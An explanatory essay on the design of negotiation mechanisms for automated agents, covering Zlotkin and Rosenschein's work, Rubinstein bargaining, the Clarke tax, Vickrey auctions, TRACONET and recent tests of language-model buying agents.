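Sometimes an agent's goal is easy to see but its worth is not. When two cars approach an intersection, their lanes show where they are going, but not how much each driver would mind waiting. Zlotkin and Rosenschein consider agents that know each other's goals and costs alone, and declare their worths simultaneously before negotiating over plans that achieve both goals. They compare a strict mechanism with a tolerant one, which share two rules:

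- If both agents declare at least their cost alone, they negotiate as if the declarations were true.
- If only one does, it may make the other a take-it-or-leave-it offer or pursue its own goal alone.

The mechanisms differ when each agent declares a worth below the cost of achieving its goal alone, implying that neither would pursue its goal by itself. The strict mechanism ends the talks and neither agent acts, while the tolerant mechanism lets them negotiate anyway, since they may be able to do together what neither would do alone.

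The stricter blocks encounter, where each goal costs 8 alone and the joint plan costs 8 in total, illustrates the difference. Suppose each goal is really worth 7. The table gives the agents' true utilities, with agent 1's first.

| Declared worths (agent 1, agent 2) | Strict mechanism | Tolerant mechanism |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 7 | 0/0 | 3/3 |
| 7, 3 | 0/0 | 1/5 |
| 3, 3 | 0/0 | 0/0 |

The strict mechanism rules out a deal that would have given each agent a utility of 3. The tolerant one allows that deal but gives each agent a reason to understate its worth. If agent 2 declares a worth of 3, it is certain to get the lower-cost role, and its utility rises from 3 to 5. If both agents do this, their declared worths total only 6, less than the cost of the plan, and they get nothing. Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that agents may not risk such a lie in practice, because they do not know each other's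 true worths.

They conclude that the strict mechanism is more stable and the tolerant one more efficient, but the two give different results in only one of the nine combinations of costs and worths they analyse. In that combination, neither agent would pursue its goal alone, but both would gain from cooperating.

Even there, the result depends on their assumption that a rational agent never declares more than its true worth. If each agent in the example declared 8, they would negotiate under either mechanism, and each would expect to spend 4 and gain 3. An agent that declared more would do more of the work, and one that declared less would let the other make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. Neither could gain by changing its declaration alone, so a small exaggeration would make the strict mechanism stable and efficient in this case.

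Compromise encounters cause problems for both mechanisms. Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that each agent declare the cost of achieving its own goal alone plus half of the extra cost of achieving both goals, unless its true worth is lower. In the original compromise encounter, this is 2 + ½ × (8 − 4) = 4. But if the true worths are 3 and 6, as before, the agents declare 3 and 4. The total of 7 is less than the cost of 8 for achieving both goals, so they miss a deal that would have given each agent 1/2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein conjecture that adding semi-cooperative or multi-plan deals would solve this problem, but do not prove it.

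They claim in their conclusion to have incentive compatible mechanisms for unknown worths. Their analysis contradicts this, because in the strategies they recommend, agents declare only as much worth as they need to reach a deal, which is often less than their true worth.

### Goals by degree

In a state oriented domain, a goal that an agent has almost achieved is worth no more than one it has not started. *Compromise in negotiation* (1996) replaces the fixed set of acceptable states with a worth function, which gives every possible final state a value for the agent. In the resulting worth oriented domain, agents can relax their goals by settling for states that are less than ideal.

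The standard example is a multi-agent version of the Tileworld, a test problem introduced by the AI researcher Martha Pollack. Agents move around a grid with obstacles and push tiles into holes. Each hole has a value for one or more of the agents. An agent most wants all of its holes filled, but is better off with some filled than none.

Suppose there are only two tiles, and each agent has two holes, worth 7 and 3 to it and nothing to the other agent. Pushing a tile into any hole costs 2. If each agent's goal were to fill both of its holes, the goals would conflict, and a coin toss to decide who fills both would give each agent an expected gain of ½ × (10 − 4) = 3. With worth functions, filling one hole also has value, so each agent can push one tile into its more valuable hole and gain 7 − 2 = 5. Both gain more than they would expect from the coin toss, although neither fills both of its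 holes.

*Compromise in negotiation* uses multi-plan deals for this purpose, in which the agents bargain over how far to satisfy each agent and, at the same time, over the joint plan for doing so. They can still toss a coin between two final states, but each state may now be a compromise.

### What the broader domains give up

Task oriented domains are a subset of state oriented domains, which are a subset of worth oriented domains. A mechanism for worth oriented domains can therefore handle all three, but the guarantees for the narrower classes do not extend to the broader ones.

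In a state oriented domain, the presence of another agent can leave both worse off, and a losing agent may work without achieving anything. To calculate utilities, the agents now need to know what each goal is worth, as well as the task lists and a shared cost function. That worth depends on the owner's preferences and is hard for anyone else to check. Zlotkin and Rosenschein found that some lies about tasks never benefit the liar, but they have no matching result about false goals.

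A worth function makes compromise easier but requires even more information. A designer has to assign a value to every possible outcome, and the negotiating agents need to know those values too. An agent can also lie about how much it prefers one state to another, as well as about which states it would accept.

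## Two other designs: bargaining against the clock and agreements with payments

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's agents can negotiate for as long as they like without penalty, and they compensate each other only with work or with better odds in a lottery. Other designs from the same years changed one of these conditions. Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist, and Jonathan Wilkenfeld, a political scientist, penalized delay. Eithan Ephrati and Rosenschein, and later Tuomas Sandholm, let the agents make payments.

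### Taking turns to make offers

When two agents take turns proposing how to divide a pie and lose nothing by waiting, any split can be an equilibrium, because one agent can insist on its demand forever. In *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982), the economist Ariel Rubinstein made the agents impatient. Agent 1 proposes a division of a pie of size 1. Agent 2 accepts it, or refuses and makes a counterproposal in the next round, and so on. In one version of the model, each round of delay multiplies the value of any share by d₁ for agent 1 and by d₂ for agent 2. These discount rates lie between 0 and 1 and are close to 1 for patient agents.

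The reasoning works backwards and is easiest to follow when the talks have a fixed end. Suppose there are three rounds and both rates are 0.9.

1. In round 3, agent 1 proposes. Agent 2 gets nothing if it refuses, so agent 1 keeps the whole pie.
2. In round 2, agent 2 proposes. Agent 1 could wait for the whole pie, which is worth 0.9 to it now, so agent 2 offers 0.9 and keeps 0.1.
3. In round 1, agent 1 proposes. Agent 2 could wait for 0.1, which is worth 0.09 now, so agent 1 offers 0.09 and keeps 0.91.

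Agent 2 accepts at once, so rounds 2 and 3 never happen. The split depends heavily on who would have made the last offer. With two rounds, agent 1 would keep 0.1. This effect fades as more rounds are allowed, and with 50 rounds agent 1 keeps about 0.52.

With no last round, the same reasoning gives two equations. Let x be the share agent 1 keeps when it proposes, and y the share agent 2 keeps when it does. Each offers the other just enough to make waiting pointless:

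1 − x = d₂y and 1 − y = d₁x

Solving for x gives

x = (1 − d₂) / (1 − d₁d₂).

If both rates are 0.9, this is 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53, so the first proposer has a small advantage. The advantage shrinks as delay reduces the value of a deal less, and at rates of 0.99 the first proposer keeps 0.503. Patience matters more than proposing first. If agent 2's rate falls to 0.8 while agent 1's stays at 0.9, agent 1 keeps 0.71.

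Rubinstein's solution is the only subgame perfect equilibrium, meaning its strategies are in equilibrium from every point in the talks onward, including points the agents never reach. This rules out the stubborn agent. Suppose an agent always demands 0.9, and its opponent offers it 0.85. If the agent refuses, it can get at best 0.9 a round later, which is worth only 0.81 now. It would do better to accept, so its threat to refuse is not credible.

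The outcome depends heavily on the form that losses from delay take. Rubinstein also considered agents that each lose a fixed amount per round. If agent 1 loses less per round than agent 2, it gets the entire pie, however small the difference. If it loses more, it keeps only an amount equal to agent 2's loss per round. A programmer who chooses the wrong form of loss could therefore build an agent that gives away almost everything.

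### Sharing out work

Kraus and Wilkenfeld adapted this model to agents that have to share a job, treating the work an agent avoids as the "pie". In their 1991 example, two agents must paint a wall. One has the paint and the other has the brush, so neither can start alone, and each wants to do as little of the painting as possible.

They give the agent with the brush a discount rate of 0.9 and the agent with the paint a rate of 0.8. If the agent with the paint proposes first, it should avoid 0.1/0.28 of the work, or 36%, and paint the other 64%. The article says it paints only 29%, but that figure comes from swapping the two rates. It also contradicts the article's remark that the agent that loses more from delay does more of the work.

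Kraus and Wilkenfeld removed Zlotkin and Rosenschein's rule against taking back a concession. Their agents may withdraw any offer and keep talking forever, but they have no reason to. Kraus and Wilkenfeld wrote that, unlike Zlotkin and Rosenschein, they made no assumption about the agents' protocol, which is an odd description because their agents take turns, and taking turns is a protocol.

Real jobs often involve items that can't be split, such as packages or blocks, and economists had rarely studied bargaining over a short list of possible deals. Kraus and Wilkenfeld gave an example with three possible ways to divide the work, where the agents still agree in the first round. They also let an agent opt out, for instance by buying its own brush or covering the wall with wallpaper.

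### When one agent gains from delay

Sometimes one agent benefits while the talks last, for example because it is already using the computer that the other wants to share. The other agent's ability to leave limits how much it can stall.

In an invented example, two agents bargain over 100 hours of computer time. Agent 1 is using the computer now and gains the equivalent of 3 hours from each round of talks, while agent 2 loses the equivalent of 5. Agent 2 can rent a computer elsewhere, and would do so rather than let agent 1 have more than 60 hours in the first round or 59 in the second. An agent can opt out only in reply to an offer.

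If agent 1 proposes first, it asks for 60 hours and agent 2 accepts. If agent 2 proposes first, agent 1 could wait until the next round, ask for 59 hours, and also gain 3 from the delay. Agent 2 therefore offers 63 to make agent 1 settle now, since waiting would be as bad for agent 2 as giving up 64. Proposing first hurts agent 2 because it postpones agent 2's threat to leave.

Now suppose agent 2 loses only 2 hours for each round of delay. In the first round it will give up at most 61 hours, and agent 1 will accept no fewer than 62, so they agree in the second round, on 59 hours. Both prefer this, since agent 1 gains more from the extra round than agent 2 loses.

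The general version of this result comes from Kraus and Wilkenfeld (1993), in *A Strategic Negotiations Model with Applications to an International Crisis*. They built the model around a hypothetical hijacking in which Israel and the hijackers negotiate over how many of 800 prisoners to release, with Egypt as a third party. Israel loses from delay throughout, while the hijackers gain from publicity for the first ten periods and lose after that. Israel can opt out by launching a military operation, and the hijackers by blowing up the plane. With the utilities Kraus and Wilkenfeld assigned, the two sides agree in the first period, provided Egypt's behaviour is fixed and known.

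Early agreement is possible because each agent has full information and can work out where the talks would lead. The proposer can therefore offer that outcome immediately, adjusted for the delay, and spare both agents the burden of further talks. The result also depends on agreements being enforced, because a government that promised to release prisoners could otherwise change its mind once the hostages were safe.

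The model is harder to extend to larger groups. In *Negotiations Over Time in a Multi-Agent Environment*, Kraus and Wilkenfeld describe three robots on a satellite that must move a telescope. Any two can do the job, so each can look for a partner, and the talks end after at most a small delay. But Kraus and Wilkenfeld warn that alternating offers usually give disappointing results when every agent in a group of three or more has to agree.

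### What private information changes

Suppose agent 1 has a discount rate of 0.9 but does not know whether agent 2's rate is 0.9 or 0.5. Agent 1 can make a safe offer of 0.47, which agent 2 would accept at either rate, and keep 0.53. Or it can make a tougher offer of about 0.26.

An impatient agent 2 would accept the tougher offer. If it refused and pretended to be patient, it could get 0.53 a round later, but that is worth only 0.26 to it now. A patient agent 2 would refuse and propose to keep 0.53 for itself, and agent 1 would then accept 0.47 a round late, which is worth 0.43.

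The tougher offer is better for agent 1 if it believes the chance of an impatient opponent is more than about one third. If agent 2 is patient, it refuses, and the one-round delay loses a tenth of the pie's value. The delay serves a purpose, because the refusal proves that agent 2 is patient. Secrecy also benefits an impatient agent, which would get only 0.09 if agent 1 knew its rate.

Kraus and Wilkenfeld did not expect real or even simulated crises to end in the first or second period. They thought delays would appear once they dropped the assumption of full information and let the third party act. However, Kraus, Wilkenfeld and Zlotkin (1995), in *Multiagent negotiation under time constraints*, report efficient agreements without delay even in some situations with incomplete information. Kraus (1997), looking back on the whole project in *Negotiation and cooperation in multi-agent environments*,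 is more cautious and says that some combinations of conditions lead to minor delays.

Kraus also describes how much work remained after choosing a model from game theory. In one application, information servers with different owners had to agree where to store new data sets. The researchers had to construct a utility function from storage costs, retrieval costs and the distances between servers, whereas game theorists usually assume that players know their own utilities. The agents also needed a quick way to search for good strategies, because nobody could list the possible allocations before the data arrived. Kraus reports a proof that the negotiated allocations were better than those from the fixed policy such systems then used.

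### Voting with a tax

Ephrati and Rosenschein (1991) argue in *The Clarke Tax as a Consensus Mechanism Among Automated Agents* that if bargaining is meant to find out what the agents want, a method that makes them reveal it directly could replace most of the talk. They took the method from the economist Edward Clarke, who published it in 1971.

Each agent states how much each option is worth to it, in money or another common unit, and the group chooses the option with the highest total. For each agent, the group then works out which option would have won without that agent's vote. If it is a different option, the agent pays a tax equal to the loss its vote caused the others, measured by their stated values.

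Suppose three agents choose between X and Y.

| Agent | Value of X over Y | Total of the other two | Choice without this agent | Tax | Gain from X after tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +30 | −15 | Y | 15 | 15 |
| 2 | +10 | +5 | X | 0 | 10 |
| 3 | −25 | +40 | X | 0 | −25 |

The values add up to +15, so X wins. Without agent 1, Y would have won by 15, so agent 1 pays 15.

Lying does not help any of them. Agent 1 cannot lower its tax by claiming a smaller value, because the tax depends only on the other two votes. If it claims less than 15, it escapes the tax but loses an option worth 30 to it. Agent 3 could make Y win by claiming that it would lose more than 40 if X won, but it would then pay a tax of 40 to avoid a loss of 25. Agent 2 already gets what it wants and pays no tax. The same reasoning applies whatever the others claim, so honesty is each agent's best strategy even if the others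 lie. This is a stronger property than equilibrium, which requires only that honesty be an agent's best strategy when the others are honest.

Payments are essential here. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that if three or more options can win, every voting rule without payments either can be manipulated or lets one voter decide everything.

### Where the tax goes

The group cannot keep the tax money, because agents could then gain by misstating their values. Suppose agents 2 and 3 shared agent 1's tax equally. Agent 3 could then claim a value of −39 instead of −25. X would still win, by 1, but agent 1's tax would rise to 29 and agent 3's share from 7.5 to 14.5. Agent 2 could gain in the same way by claiming −4. If both did this, Y would win and agent 2 would lose the option it wanted.

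The money therefore has to leave the group, and the loss can be large. X is worth 15 more than Y to the three agents together, but the tax is also 15, so they end up no better off in total than if they had chosen Y. Ephrati and Rosenschein point out that the total tax tends to fall as the group grows, since a single vote is then less likely to change the result.

Ephrati and Rosenschein's remedy is to divide the society into separate voting groups of agents whose goals overlap or conflict, and to pay each group's taxes to agents in the other groups. An agent without money could pay later by working towards another agent's goal. This requires records of who owes what, and they left open how to stop an agent from joining one group after another to avoid its debts.

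### What the agents vote on

In Clarke's scheme, the voters already have a list of options, but Ephrati and Rosenschein's agents have to create one. They collect every agent's goals and build the largest sets of goals that do not contradict one another. Each agent then has to decide how much each resulting state of the world is worth.

In one example, three agents want different arrangements of blocks that would take them 2, 3 and 4 moves to build alone. If agents value only states that fully satisfy their goals, the group chooses the third agent's arrangement and that agent pays a tax of 3. If agents value a state by how many moves it saves them toward their goals, the group chooses a state one move away from each goal and no agent pays a tax.

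The agents must also divide the work of reaching the chosen state, and must fix the shares before the vote. If the agents that valued the result most had to do most of the work, each agent would have a reason to understate how much it valued the result. Equal shares avoid this, but an agent may then have to work towards a state it voted against.

Agent 3 in the earlier table also cannot refuse the outcome. It loses 25 and receives nothing, whereas in a negotiation it could have insisted on the conflict deal. The scheme suits agents that must accept a group decision, but an owner who is free to stay out might do so.

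Ephrati and Rosenschein acknowledge that coalitions can manipulate the tax. Suppose agents 1 and 2 value X at only +1 each, while agent 3 still values it at −25. Honest voting would choose Y. But if agents 1 and 2 each claim +50, X wins by 75. If either of their votes were removed, X would still win by 25, so neither agent pays any tax. The colluders gain 2 in total and agent 3 loses 25. The danger seems greater for programs than for people, because one owner could enter two agents under different names and have them collude.

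Ephrati and Rosenschein's *Distributed consensus mechanisms for self-interested heterogeneous agents* lists two more drawbacks. Agents have to reveal their preferences, and they need a central agent to count the votes. A company willing to report its valuations truthfully to win a vote may not want a competitor to read them afterwards.

### Trading deliveries for money

Sandholm (1993), in *An Implementation of the Contract Net Protocol Based on Marginal Cost Calculations*, used payments to trade single tasks. Smith's contract net did not specify how a node should decide what to announce, bid and award. Sandholm filled this gap with TRACONET, a program for delivery companies that have their own trucks and separate interests. Each dispatch centre has an agent that first plans the centre's own routes and then looks for deliveries to trade.

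The agents base their prices on marginal cost, the change in total cost from adding or removing a task. Write c(T) for the cost of the best routes for a set of deliveries T. The two formulas, as Vidal gives them in *Contract Net Task Allocation*, amount to

cost of adding S = c(T ∪ S) − c(T)

saving from removing S = c(T) − c(T without S).

Suppose centre A would save 80 by dropping a delivery, and centre B, which already has a truck going that way, could add it for 30. The trade then works as follows:

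1. A announces the delivery with a maximum price of 80.
2. B's cost is lower than this, so it bids 30. The bid is binding.
3. A waits for other bids, checks that giving up the delivery still saves money, and awards it to the lowest bidder. It tells the losers, so that they can stop reserving space on their trucks.
4. In Sandholm's test, the price is halfway between the announced maximum and the bid. A pays B 55, and each centre gains 25.

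Without money, A would have to find a delivery to take in return, or the two would have to hold a lottery, as the postmen did.

Marginal costs also show why trading deliveries one at a time can be a mistake. If a truck has two packages for the same distant town, removing one saves almost nothing because the truck still has to go there, but removing both saves the whole trip. TRACONET's more refined methods therefore group deliveries and offer them as a set. The centres can still miss a swap that would benefit them both if neither half of it is profitable alone, because TRACONET does not let a bidder answer with a different set of deliveries.

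Another problem arises when a centre has several bids outstanding, because it calculates each as if none of the others will succeed. If it wins two deliveries in opposite directions, it has to honour both bids, even though serving both may cost more than it bid in total. The safe method is to bid for the worst case, but that takes longer to calculate.

### The Finnish test

Sandholm tested TRACONET on one week of real vehicle and delivery data from five dispatch centres around Finland, three owned by one company and two by another. Together the centres had 771 deliveries and 77 vehicles. Each agent ran on its own workstation and went through its cycle of bidding, awarding and announcing 100 to 200 times in half an hour. Sandholm reports considerable savings in transport costs, including savings of 9%, 11% and 17%.

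Sandholm also compared letting agents have many announcements and bids open at once with limiting each agent to one announcement and one bid. Without the limit, the agents' costs fell faster per cycle but sometimes rose for a while because of unprofitable awards. With it, costs fell steadily at every centre.

This is much better evidence than the invented disputes behind PERSUADER, since the trucks and deliveries were real. But the companies did not hand over packages based on the program's output. The starting routes also came from a quick approximate method, so trading might have saved less if each centre had planned its routes better.

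The test also did not show how the agents would behave if their owners wanted to exploit one another, because all five were programmed to bid their estimated costs. In the example above, B can see A's maximum of 80 in the announcement. If B has no competitors, it could bid 70 instead of 30. The price would rise to 75, B's gain would rise from 25 to 45, and A's would fall to 5. Sandholm thought that paying the winner its own bid would be closer to real competition, but this would also reward B for bidding high.

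### The carpool again

Ann and Ben's school run, where there are ten minutes to save, shows the separate effects of time and money. Suppose they value a minute equally and can pay each other in units worth one minute.

| Design | Ann's gain | Ben's gain | Who can gain by lying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating offers, with Ann first and both rates at 0.9 | 5.3 | 4.7 | An agent that can pass as more patient |
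| Clarke tax | 0 | 0 | Neither alone |
| Marginal-cost trade | 5 | 5 | Either |

Under alternating offers, Ben drives the shared trip on about 53% of mornings. The agents agree on this split without an arbiter or a concession rule, but only because each knows how impatient the other is.

Each parent values the other's driving at 10, so a vote under the Clarke tax is a tie. Whoever wins the tie leaves the other worse off by 10 and must pay that amount to an outsider. When both parents vote honestly, the tax uses up the whole benefit of sharing the trip. Adding a coin toss as an option does not help, because each parent would then pay 5.

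In a marginal-cost trade, Ben offers to pay up to 10 to get rid of the trip, and Ann can add it at no cost because she is going to that school anyway. They settle on a price of 5 and waste nothing. But if Ann claims the trip would cost her 8, the price rises to 9 and Ben keeps only 1.

Both payment schemes also need a common unit, which Nash's product and Rubinstein's formula do not. If Ann counted every minute as two, her discount rate would stay the same, but her vote under the Clarke tax would count double.

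## Rules of Encounter: a proposal to the designers of agents, and its assumptions

Zlotkin and Rosenschein proposed that the companies that build agents meet, compare the available negotiation rules and adopt some of them as a standard, since no company has to follow the rules the two had worked out for postmen and block-moving robots. They made this proposal in the 1994 book *Rules of Encounter* and in an invited lecture that Rosenschein gave in Chambéry in 1993.

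### A meeting of designers

The lecture's example is hand-held computers that arrange meetings for their owners. Engineers from IBM, Apple, Toshiba and Sony meet to decide how their agents will reach agreements. One wants fast agreements, even if they are not the best possible. Another worries about agents that manipulate honest ones, and a third mainly wants the average utility to be high. The researchers let the engineers choose among these goals, but can tell them what each set of rules would lead to. One set might always produce the highest total gain but leave one agent badly off, while another might keep the gains close together but make everyone's slightly smaller.

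Rosenschein and Zlotkin divide the design of a mechanism into three steps. The designers first define the domain by specifying what counts as a goal, what the agents can do and what each action costs. They then choose a protocol. They have less control over the last step, the strategy, because each company writes its own program. The researchers can only recommend a strategy and prove that no company would do better with a different one. Rosenschein and Zlotkin therefore study two societies, the designers who choose the rules and the machines that interact under them.

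They compare this to a tax on pollution, which can change the behaviour of a company that doesn't care about clean air. Yoram Moses, Yoav Shoham and Moshe Tennenholtz had proposed "social laws" for agents, rules that keep them from interfering with each other so that they seldom need to negotiate. Such laws save a lot of work while the agents are running, but they assume a designer who controls every agent. If a law is burdensome to obey, a company can gain by leaving it out of its program while its rivals obey.

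### Five criteria

Zlotkin and Rosenschein suggest that the engineers judge a mechanism by five criteria:

- **Efficiency:** The agents should not waste possible gains. Deals should be Pareto optimal and, as a secondary aim, have a high total utility.
- **Stability:** No company should gain by departing from the recommended strategy.
- **Simplicity:** The agents should need little computation and few messages.
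- **Distribution:** There should be no central decision maker, which could slow the whole system down or stop it by failing.
- **Symmetry:** The rules should not favour an agent for an irrelevant reason, such as who made it. An agent may still do worse because it arrived with more work.

Efficiency depends on stability. If a company can gain by departing from an efficient strategy, it will, and its rivals will then spend effort trying to outguess it. Stability matters even more in an open system, where new agents keep arriving with strategies that the designers who agreed on the rules have never seen.

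The criteria can also conflict. The monotonic concession protocol with pure deals cannot be both stable and efficient, and the Clarke tax sacrifices efficiency and distribution for stability.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein's two articles from October 1996 contradict each other on whether the deal with the highest total utility must be Pareto optimal. It must be, because any change that helped one agent without harming another would raise the total.

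### The telephone auction

The lecture illustrated the criteria with long-distance telephone calls. American customers at the time each chose one default carrier, but a chip in the telephone could instead collect bids from all the carriers' computers each time the customer dialled. In the example, the lowest prices per minute that the carriers would accept, including a reasonable profit, are 18 cents for MCI, 20 for AT&T and 23 for Sprint.

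If the lowest bidder wins and receives its own bid, MCI has a reason to ask for more than 18 cents. If it guesses that no rival will bid below 22, it might bid 21. AT&T would then win at 20, although MCI could have carried the call for less. The carriers also have a reason to spend money on predicting each other's bids, for example by finding out which of a rival's switching stations are down. The lecture described this protocol as distributed and symmetric, but not stable, simple or efficient.

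Under Vickrey's rule, the lowest bidder still wins but receives the amount of the second-lowest bid. The table shows what happens if the other two carriers bid honestly.

| MCI's bid | Winner receives its own bid | Winner receives the second-lowest bid |
|---|---|---|
| 18 (honest) | MCI wins and gets 18 | MCI wins and gets 20 |
| 19 | MCI wins and gets 19 | MCI wins and gets 20 |
| 21 | AT&T wins and gets 20 | AT&T wins and gets 21 |

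As in the contract net with payments, honest bidding is the best strategy under this rule, whatever the others do. For example, if MCI bid 1 cent and another carrier bid 10, MCI would have to carry the call for 8 cents less than it needs. The lecture gave this protocol full marks on all five criteria.

The lecture described the extra 2 cents a minute as a premium the customer pays for these advantages. But the comparison assumes that MCI would bid 18 under the first rule, even though that rule gives it a reason to bid higher. If MCI knew its rivals' costs, it would bid just under 20, and the customer would pay about the same under either rule.

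Vickrey's rule has other weaknesses. If AT&T agreed to bid 23 cents as a favour to MCI, MCI would receive 23 cents instead of 20. The telephone could also underpay MCI by inventing a second bid of 18.1 cents after seeing MCI's bid. MCI could not detect this unless it could check the other bids.

The auction is also easier to design than most of the encounters in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's work. It assigns one call, each carrier reports a single number, and the customer pays in money. Two postmen can divide their letters in many ways, and in Zlotkin and Rosenschein's model they cannot pay each other.

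### Programs as players

Zlotkin and Rosenschein thought that game theory suited programs better than people because programs are consistent and predictable. A program has no emotions, humour or fears, its attitude to risk is clear, and its utility can be an actual number in its code. They admitted that programs, like people, lack the unlimited reasoning power that game theory often assumes. Agents that bargain with people became a separate research subject. The review *Can Automated Agents Proficiently Negotiate With Humans?* has sections on seven designs, including the Diplomat Agent and the QOAgent.

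The designers can agree on a strategy and write it into their agents, so Zlotkin and Rosenschein usually required only a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent gains by changing its strategy alone. They did not require the strategy to remain best at every later stage, as Rubinstein's solution does, or to be best whatever the other agents do, as honest bidding is under Vickrey's rule. If an agent would gain by changing its strategy later, the designers can add a penalty for breaking a public commitment.

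Driving on one side of the road shows why this can be enough. Nobody gains by switching sides alone, whether everyone else drives on the left or the right, so the people who meet to set the rule can pick either side.

But each company has to trust that the others have adopted the standard, since a strategy that is best against the recommended one may do badly against something else. MCI would not need this trust in the telephone auction. A Nash equilibrium also doesn't protect against two companies changing their programs together. And if one equilibrium favours IBM while another favours Apple, the engineers first have to negotiate which to choose, without an agreed protocol.

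### Assumptions about what agents want

Zlotkin and Rosenschein list six assumptions: agents maximise expected utility, treat each negotiation separately, have comparable utilities, have equal abilities, keep their commitments and cannot pay one another. Much of their work also assumes that goals stay fixed during a negotiation and that everyone knows what each task costs.

Rosenschein and Zlotkin illustrate expected-utility maximisation with an agent that prefers a 51% chance of $100 to a certain $50. Many owners would rather have the $50. An agent can respect this and still maximise expected utility by assigning less utility to the second $50 than to the first. The example therefore makes the stronger assumption that the agent cares only about the average amount of money. That is reasonable for an agent that makes many small deals, but less so for one that is selling its owner's house.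 If an agent faced the choice between the gamble and the $50 10,000 times, always gambling would bring in about $510,000 on average instead of $500,000, with only about a 2% chance of doing worse.

Rules of Encounter also assumes that designers can convert their agents' utilities into common units. This is hard if one agent saves its owner an hour and another saves its owner an embarrassing meeting. But the theory needs common units less than its list of assumptions suggests, because Nash's product rule works without them. The units matter for the secondary aim of a high total utility and for choosing between deals whose products tie.

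The assumption that goals are fixed most clearly distinguishes Rules of Encounter from the work of Sycara, who studied how agents can change one another's goals. The assumption is plausible for a postman, since no argument will change the addresses on the letters. It is less plausible for a union that might give up a wage demand in exchange for seats on the company's board.

Fixed goals make the proofs about lying much easier. To show that an agent gains nothing by lying, Zlotkin and Rosenschein compare its utility from lying with its utility from telling the truth, using the same utility function for both. If an argument could change that function during the negotiation, they would also need a rule for which version counts. Fixed goals also protect the owner, since a rival cannot persuade the agent to change them. But the agent may miss a settlement that a mediator like PERSUADER could have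 found by introducing a new issue.

### Assumptions about costs, abilities and money

Only MCI knows the lowest price it would accept to carry a call, and Vickrey's rule gives it a reason to reveal that price. The postmen don't need such a rule because they share a public map, so both know what any set of letters costs to deliver. The same assumption would be unrealistic for two telephone companies whose costs change whenever a switch fails.

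Zlotkin and Rosenschein also assume that every agent can do the same things at the same cost, and that agents have no money to pay one another. Each assumption makes the other less harmful. Suppose two couriers each have a letter for the same address. The trip would cost the first courier 10 and the second, whose van uses more fuel, 20. Without payments, under the product rule, they would toss a fair coin to decide who goes, which saves the first 5 on average and the second 10. The total cost would be lower if the first courier always went, but then the first would save nothing. If the second could pay the first 8 to make the trip, the first would gain 8 and the second 12.

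If both couriers had the same costs, it would not matter which of them the coin toss sent. Zlotkin and Rosenschein left out money because some settings may not have any. Two scheduling agents, for example, may have no sensible way to pay each other for accepting an early meeting. Delivery companies do have money, and Sandholm's test in Finland used it.

Zlotkin and Rosenschein also set aside the computation needed to find good deals, and called the design of efficient algorithms an important future phase of their research. This omission is hard to reconcile with their criterion of simplicity. Real companies would have to divide long lists of deliveries by approximate methods, and the proofs may not apply to those methods. An approximate route planner might find a 30-kilometre route for eight letters, then a 29-kilometre route when a ninth is added. This breaks the rule that adding a delivery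 never shortens the route, so if the agents negotiate with the planner's figures, the theorems about lying no longer apply.

### Assumptions about promises and later meetings

The model assumes that each negotiation is independent, with no promises about later ones. Yet the computers of two telephone companies would deal with each other constantly. The carpool agreement to drive on alternate days also covers many mornings, so it fits the model only if the whole period counts as one encounter.

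The assumption of a single encounter makes the designers' task harder in one respect than it would be in practice. A company caught lying about its traffic may find it hard to make deals later, so reputation can deter lies that would otherwise benefit the company. But repeated encounters also create new reasons to misbehave. An agent might refuse a fair deal to gain a reputation for toughness, and a proof about a single encounter does not rule this out.

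The agents must also keep their public commitments, whatever they privately prefer. Zlotkin and Rosenschein assume that somebody can monitor these commitments and enforce them if necessary. They planned to study deals that need no enforcement because no agent would gain by breaking them. They cite the game theorist Roger Myerson in noting that, when everyone can see the result of a lottery, such a deal can only be a lottery among outcomes that are already Nash equilibria.

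The carpool agreement needs no enforcement, because neither parent gains by breaking it. If a coin toss assigns the shared trip to Ann, she still has to take her own child to that school, and taking Ben's child along requires no extra driving. Ben has no reason to drive as well. The postmen's lottery does need enforcement, because the loser may have to walk farther than its own letters require.

### Reception and later standards

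Rosenschein says that *Rules of Encounter* is the most frequently cited of these early publications and that this line of research was the first to bring mechanism design into artificial intelligence. A 1997 collection, *Readings in Agents*, reprinted the magazine version of the lecture. The course notes *Protocols for Negotiation in literature* explain the book using the five criteria, the three kinds of domain, and the assumptions that encounters are isolated, agents have equal abilities and there is no money.

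Technology companies have since published standards for agents, but these deal mainly with other problems. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes several. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents communicate directly. Google also developed a payment protocol that uses cryptographically signed "Mandates", working with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal.

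Zlotkin and Rosenschein had deliberately left such matters aside. They assumed that agents could communicate and asked how they would then reach an agreement. A signed payment mandate might help make a deal binding, but it does not determine how two agents should divide the gain from it.

### Language models as buyers and sellers

Agents built on language models test the claim that programs are close to game theory's ideal players. A language model is a program, but no engineer wrote out its bargaining strategy. Its owner instructs it in English and learns what it will do largely by watching it. *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026) examines whether the properties theorists have proved for matching mechanisms still appear when language models make the decisions.

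Bansal and colleagues at Microsoft built a simulated market in which some agents buy for customers and others sell for restaurants or contractors. The buying agents search for businesses, exchange messages with them, receive proposals and pay. The market comes in two sizes, one with 33 customers and 99 businesses and the other with 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's utility is

value × fit − price.

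The fit is 1 if the purchase meets all the customer's requirements and 0 otherwise, and the value is twice the average price of the items the customer wants. Suppose a customer wants a dish that costs $11 on average, at a restaurant with outdoor seating. A restaurant that offers both for $10 gives a utility of 22 − 10 = 12. A restaurant that sells the dish for $9 but has no outdoor seating gives a utility of 0 − 9 = −9.

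When the market showed each buying agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total utility for the customers. When agents had to run their own searches, going from 3 results to 100 lowered that total by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. An ideal agent would never lose from having more options, because it could ignore the extra ones.

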